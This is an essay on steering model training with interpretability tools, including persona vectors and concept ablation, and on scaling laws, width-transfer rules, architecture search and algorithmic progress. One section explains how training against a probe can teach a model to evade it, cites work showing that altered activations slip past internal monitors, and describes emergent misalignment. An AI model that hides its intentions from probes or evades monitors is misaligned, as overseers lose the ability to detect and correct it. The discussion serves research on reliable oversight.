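In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction for a trait, such as flattery, by contrasting a model's answers under instructions that encouraged the trait with its answers under instructions that discouraged it. Lindsey's group found a direction for awareness of being tested in a similar way. Chen and colleagues tested the method on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, mainly for flattery, hallucination and "evil". When they fine-tuned the models on various datasets, how far the activations shifted along each direction closely tracked how much of the trait the models then showed, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.97.

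To stop a dataset from teaching a model a trait, Chen and colleagues added the trait's direction to the model's activations during training and left it out afterwards. Adding the direction pushes the model towards the trait, but if it already produces the flattery found in the data, for example, training should build less flattery into the weights. They also tried the more obvious remedy of subtracting the direction from the finished model. Both methods reduced the traits, but adding the direction during training did less harm to the model's general abilities.

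Helena Casademunt and colleagues do the opposite in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They remove an unwanted direction during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn the task without it. For a direction v of length 1, the calculation is

activations in training = h − (h · v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Once training ends, they stop removing anything.

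Their main test was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They found candidate directions with sparse autoencoders and with a standard statistical method, then chose which to remove by reading the text that activated each one. Removing those directions during fine-tuning cut harmful answers about tenfold compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without making the model worse at the narrow task.

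This method depends more on reading the network than the other training methods described here. Someone has to interpret a direction before deciding that the model should learn without it, whereas a hallucination probe needs only labelled examples. The method probably works best when the task doesn't require the unwanted concept, as is the case here, because a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious. If the task did require the concept, training would strongly favor rebuilding it in another direction.

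### When training fools the instrument

The main objection to training guided by internal measurements is that the model may learn to satisfy the measurement without serving its purpose. Suppose a probe detects false claims by measuring activity along one direction. Training can lower the reading by making the model more truthful. It can also move the same information to a direction the probe doesn't measure, in which case the model is no more truthful than before and the probe no longer detects its false claims.

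In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues provided evidence that this can happen. They showed that attackers could alter a model's activations enough to evade several kinds of internal monitor while the harmful behaviour continued. Goodfire also accepts that naive training against a probe fails in this way.

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent it by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text that the trained model writes, but its weights don't change during training, so the trained model can't increase its reward by rearranging its own activations. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the copy's. But a model could still learn to write wrong corrections that score well when the probes are run on the frozen copy. To make this harder, the researchers also rewarded text that was legible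 and on topic. They found no sign that the model had learned to evade the probes, though they warn that this might change with more training. This evidence comes from one task, and from the company that sells the approach.

Developers also want to use interpretability to check finished models, as Amodei proposes, but a tool that has shaped a model's training is no longer an independent check on it. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training and keeping different, more compute-intensive ones for the final test, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. It calls such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. Separate tools may also miss the same problems if they depend on the same assumptions about how networks store information.

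This matters more when researchers have no other way to find out the truth. They can look up the claims a model makes when they are training it not to hallucinate, so they would notice if the probe's readings improved but the answers did not. If they were training a model not to hide its intentions, they might have no such check, and might not be able to tell whether it had become honest or had learned to fool the probe.

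## Design rules and automated search that do not read the weights

For years, builders of language models have chosen a model's size and how fast to train it using rules that don't depend on reading any network. They have also found many improvements by having computers try out alternatives. Both practices weaken the case for the strong claim that design can't become principled until people learn to read networks.

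### Choosing a size

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that relate a language model's loss to its size, its training text and the computation spent on it. The scaling law that changed practice came from DeepMind in 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

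loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and doubling N cuts it by 21%. The term with D is the loss added by the limited amount of text, and doubling D cuts it by 18%.

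Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a builder with a fixed budget has to trade size against text. DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their runs in three ways and concluded that 40 to 70 billion parameters would have been better for the same budget. They then trained a model at the top of that range, Chinchilla. The formula gives these values for the two models:

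| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Limited text added almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited size did. Chinchilla took roughly the same computation to train and did better on nearly every test, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%. It was more than four times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula. The rule therefore correctly predicted the effect of a change on a model that nobody had used to find it, which meets the standard set out earlier for a principled rule.

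The formula's constants were less reliable than the rule. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from the original paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted the data poorly. Their version gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

Few builders follow that ratio now, because it accounts only for the computation used in training. A model half the size of Chinchilla would need about 3.6 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, according to Besiroglu's constants. It would take 30% more computation to train but half as much to run, which is worthwhile for a company with millions of users. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), leading models use up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio to save computation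 in reinforcement learning and in use.

Loss has also become a poorer guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares several models' loss after initial training on text with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. The figures for OpenAI's models appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of Kaplan's post.

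| Model | Loss after initial training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on one index, because o3 had far more reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found the same gap between text prediction and scores in 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal loss after initial training, scores on a similar index rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about half the rate at which the best downloadable models improved overall, and a scaling law for the initial training does not predict that part of the improvement.

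Scaling laws predict much better than they explain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nobody knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponents. Candidate explanations include the structure of the data and the superposition that Yizhou Liu and colleagues studied at the output end of language models, but nobody can reliably use them to predict an exponent before training the models. Zhao (2026) likewise warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarize behaviour without identifying its full cause. DeepMind could tell from the formula that Gopher had been trained on too little text, but not what a model learns from more of it.

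### Settings that carry over from small models

The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. Companies can't afford to try ten learning rates on their largest models, so for a long time they guessed. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI published a rule for calculating how to adjust the learning rate for a larger network.

A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n products of weights and incoming activations. Before training, the weights are random, so these products largely cancel. The optimizer Adam then moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, say 0.001, regardless of the gradient's size. The resulting changes in the products add up, because training moves all the weights in directions that push the neuron the same way. If each activation is about 1, one step therefore changes the neuron's total on a similar input by about n ×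 0.001, or 0.26 at width 256 and 4.1 at width 4,096. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change in the wider layer back to 0.26.

The rule also adjusts the output, a step that Simon and colleagues trace to theoretical work on infinitely wide networks. With the usual starting weights, the features inside such a network hardly change during training, even though its answers do. Theorists call this "lazy" training. Dividing the output by the width, instead of by its square root, means the weights have to change more to produce the same answer, and the network keeps forming new features. Yang's rule sets the starting weights, the output and the learning rate together, so that each layer changes by a similar amount at any width. A setting that works best in a narrow network should then be close to the best in a wide one.

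Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the large training run. Ten full-size trials would have taken over 140 times as much compute as the tuning did. They also copied settings from a 13-million-parameter model to the 350-million-parameter BERT-large, and again beat the published results.

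The rule doesn't determine the best learning rate, so someone still has to search for it on the small model. The original version also doesn't cover weight decay, which Qiu and colleagues had to adjust separately when they used the rule to compare optimizers. Extending the rule to deeper networks is harder. Simon and colleagues describe two ways to shrink each layer's contribution as layers are added, which lead transformers to different solutions, and say it isn't clear which matters more.

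Even so, this is a clear exception to the strong claim. The rule predicts what will happen in networks nobody has trained yet, and people can check the reasoning behind it step by step. Its inventors had to know how large the activations and their changes would be, but not what any of them represented. The exception doesn't contradict Goodfire's narrower claim, which is about controlling what a model learns from each piece of data.

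### A physics of training

Simon and colleagues think such results are the beginning of a theory, which they call learning mechanics. During training, the slopes of the loss move a network through the space of possible weights, as forces in physics move objects through space. The theory would predict overall quantities, such as the loss or the average change in a layer, much as the gas laws relate pressure to volume without tracking individual molecules.

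Simon and colleagues hope that interpretability will become the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics its physics, and they expect the two fields to help each other. The comparison fits induction heads and the width rule fairly well. Researchers found induction heads by examining particular networks, as an anatomist finds an organ, while Yang and colleagues derived the width rule from how training works in general.

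They also say the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity, since researchers can measure every weight, slope and loss. This doesn't answer the complaint about opacity, which is that people can measure these numbers without knowing what they mean.

The paper gives five lines of evidence. First, mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, a network without nonlinear functions learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and ordinary networks often learn simple patterns first too. Second, networks become simpler to describe when they are large enough, and the width rule draws on the study of such networks. The other three are simple laws that researchers have found by experiment, rules for separating the effects of different settings, and patterns that recur across very different networks.

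One of the experimental laws concerns how sharply the loss curves. Take a bowl-shaped loss, ½sx², where x is a weight and s measures the curvature. With a learning rate η, each step of gradient descent does this:

new x = (1 − ηs) × old x

If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x swings back and forth but settles at the bottom. If s is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5 and the swings grow. The dividing line is s = 2/η, which is 20 here. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained real networks on all the data at every step, the curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there, and training did not break down.

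The next year Alex Damian and colleagues explained why the curvature stays there. Once the swings begin to grow, they push the weights towards flatter parts of the loss, which reduces the curvature. Later work used this explanation to predict the path of the weights closely. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

A rule about batch size is more widely used in practice. For plain gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while taking half as many steps usually gives nearly the same training run. Theorists derived this rule by treating the randomness of small batches as noise. The same approach led them to a different rule for Adam, where the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

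These successes are real but scattered. The exactly solved networks leave out much of what makes deep learning work, and each of the more realistic ones covers only part of it. Simon and colleagues accept that people still find most training methods by trial and error and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. There is better evidence that several good design rules exist than that a single theory has arrived.

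### Small tests in place of large runs

Scaling laws and the width rule do not determine which kind of layer to use. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* proposes using six small tasks to choose layers, and training a model on each task takes minutes. Three tasks test recall of key-value pairs, including one version with keys several tokens long and another with irrelevant tokens between the pairs. The others test selective copying, memorizing fixed facts, and compressing a sequence into a single token from which a layer of neurons can rebuild it. The procedure, called MAD, is based on the hypothesis that an architecture is good mainly because it does many small jobs like these efficiently.

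To check this, the researchers trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Architectures that did well on the tasks tended to have lower perplexity when trained on real text. The best new designs, which mix different kinds of layer, had up to 20% lower perplexity (a fall of about 0.22 in the loss) than a strong transformer, Hyena or Mamba trained with the same amount of computation. The ranking was most reliable within a family of similar designs, so it is less useful for judging a design unlike earlier ones.

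MAD is only a partial counterexample to the strong claim. A designer who uses it never looks inside a trained model, but interpretability research inspired some of the tasks. The compression task, for instance, comes from the finding that early layers of language models gather information from several tokens into one. The scores also explain something, because they show which skill a design lacks, though not why.

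Zeyuan Allen-Zhu used a similar approach in 2025 to develop what he calls Canon layers. He noted that academic researchers can typically train a model of about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and that at this size chance variation often hides the differences between architectures. He therefore trained models on artificial data that isolate one skill at a time. In one task, the model is given a shuffled list of links, such as "A leads to F", and has to output where a chain of several links ends.

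A Canon layer gives each token a little of the three tokens before it:

new hₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers for token t, and training sets the four lists of weights. These layers add very little overhead, and they roughly doubled the length of the chains a transformer could follow. With them, transformers with no built-in information about word order performed as well as ordinary ones, and a simple form of linear attention became competitive with Mamba-2. Allen-Zhu found some of the same benefits in models trained on real text at the academic scale. Leading models are far larger, so the gains for them remain uncertain.

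Canon layers plausibly help by freeing attention for longer distances. Without them, a transformer has to use an attention head to pass information to the next token, as the first head of the induction circuit does. A Canon layer does this directly. By comparing scores, Allen-Zhu also found that much of Mamba-2's strength comes from its own short filter. This agrees with what Arora and colleagues found when they removed the filter from Mamba, though they also traced what it did inside the model.

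### Trial and error by machine

Neural architecture search, which Olah conceded was a formidable competitor to principled design, at first used a lot of computation for small gains. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had a program design 12,800 image networks and train each one, using 800 graphics cards at a time. The best design had an error rate 0.09 percentage points lower than that of a comparable network designed by people. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that combining the same parts at random worked about as well as some leading search methods, which means that much of the credit for the earlier results belonged to the people who chose the parts.

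A 2021 search by David So and colleagues at Google did better. Their program changed the code of a transformer and kept the versions that learned fastest. Two changes accounted for most of the gain in the final design, Primer: squaring the output of the ReLU and adding a short filter across neighbouring tokens inside each attention layer. They estimated that a Primer model with 500 million parameters could match an ordinary transformer with a quarter of the computation.

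Both changes have held up unusually well. The squared ReLU did at least as well as gated layers in the 2026 retest by Zhao and colleagues, and the short filter is closely related to the filters in Mamba and to Canon layers. The search used no information about what tokens or neurons meant, yet it found this useful filter years before Arora and colleagues showed what such a filter does with the keys in a recall task. This is strong evidence against the view that a designer must understand a network to improve it, although the search did not explain why either change helped.

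Newer systems use language models to propose the changes. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, Gemini models edit a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more edits. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. The rule is short, ordinary code, so engineers could read it before using it, even though nobody could read the weights of the models that wrote it.

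Search works especially well on problems like these because the test measures exactly what the engineers want. A faster program that gives the right output is an improvement even if no one knows why it is faster. A change to an architecture is harder to judge because a test on a small model only predicts how the change will work in a large one.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an AI agent work for about two days on nanochat, his open-source code for training small language models. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20 that lowered the loss. Karpathy then applied them to a model twice as deep, where they cut the training time to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of the changes were corrections that an experienced person might have made. For example, the code normalized the inputs to attention without a multiplier to sharpen the result,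 so the model spread its attention too thinly.

Testing the changes on a larger model was important because large searches turn up designs that score well by chance. A 2025 system called ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on new designs for linear attention and reported 106 successful ones. Suppose a search tried that many equally good designs, and chance variation had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, as in the retest by Zhao and colleagues. The luckiest design would still score about 0.7 points above the average. Training the top designs again can reveal which ones were lucky, without any interpretability, but agents make the problem worse by making it easy to try thousands of designs.

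An agent can also write a reason for each change it proposes. That reason is a hypothesis, like the original explanation of why batch normalization works, and somebody has to test it separately from the change. A search that keeps whatever lowers the loss can run without that test.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean getting the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale, which makes it possible to compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training a model to the same ability two years later would take 1/36 of the computation.

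A year later, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

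The word "algorithmic" can cover improvements in training data as well as in architectures and optimizers. To separate the effect of data from everything else, Patel and Han combined each year's published training methods with every year's public training text, from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on these combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent.

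Much of the improvement in data came from filtering. Developers now train classifiers to predict which web pages will make a model better, and they check the prediction by training on the pages. This is organized trial and error, done without examining what the resulting weights represent. Patel and Han caution that filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb more poor text. They also think the main value of new architectures and training methods was to make very large training runs possible. Experiments with small models cannot measure that value.

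Their two figures together give a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far below the sixfold estimate. The estimates measure different things. Patel and Han included only public methods, left out reinforcement learning, and used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Some methods also help more at larger scales, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found.

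Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show that the measured efficiency gain from new methods depends on the scale at which they are tested. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tests the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, and the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Both figures are correct for the scale at which they were measured.

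Progress also seems to have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, which measures AI capabilities, examined 13 OpenAI models scored on the same private code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Improvement on broad tests of capability did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心.

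One possible cause of the faster progress is that AI systems now do part of the research. METR studied this with unusually close access to Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. nostalgebraist later offered another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from this training later.

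None of these accounts gives interpretability a large part in the speedup. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness a "much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a model to predict a very large amount of text. But outsiders cannot check how the leading companies find their improvements. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That evidence might show how many of the company's improvements came from an explanation and how many from trial and error.
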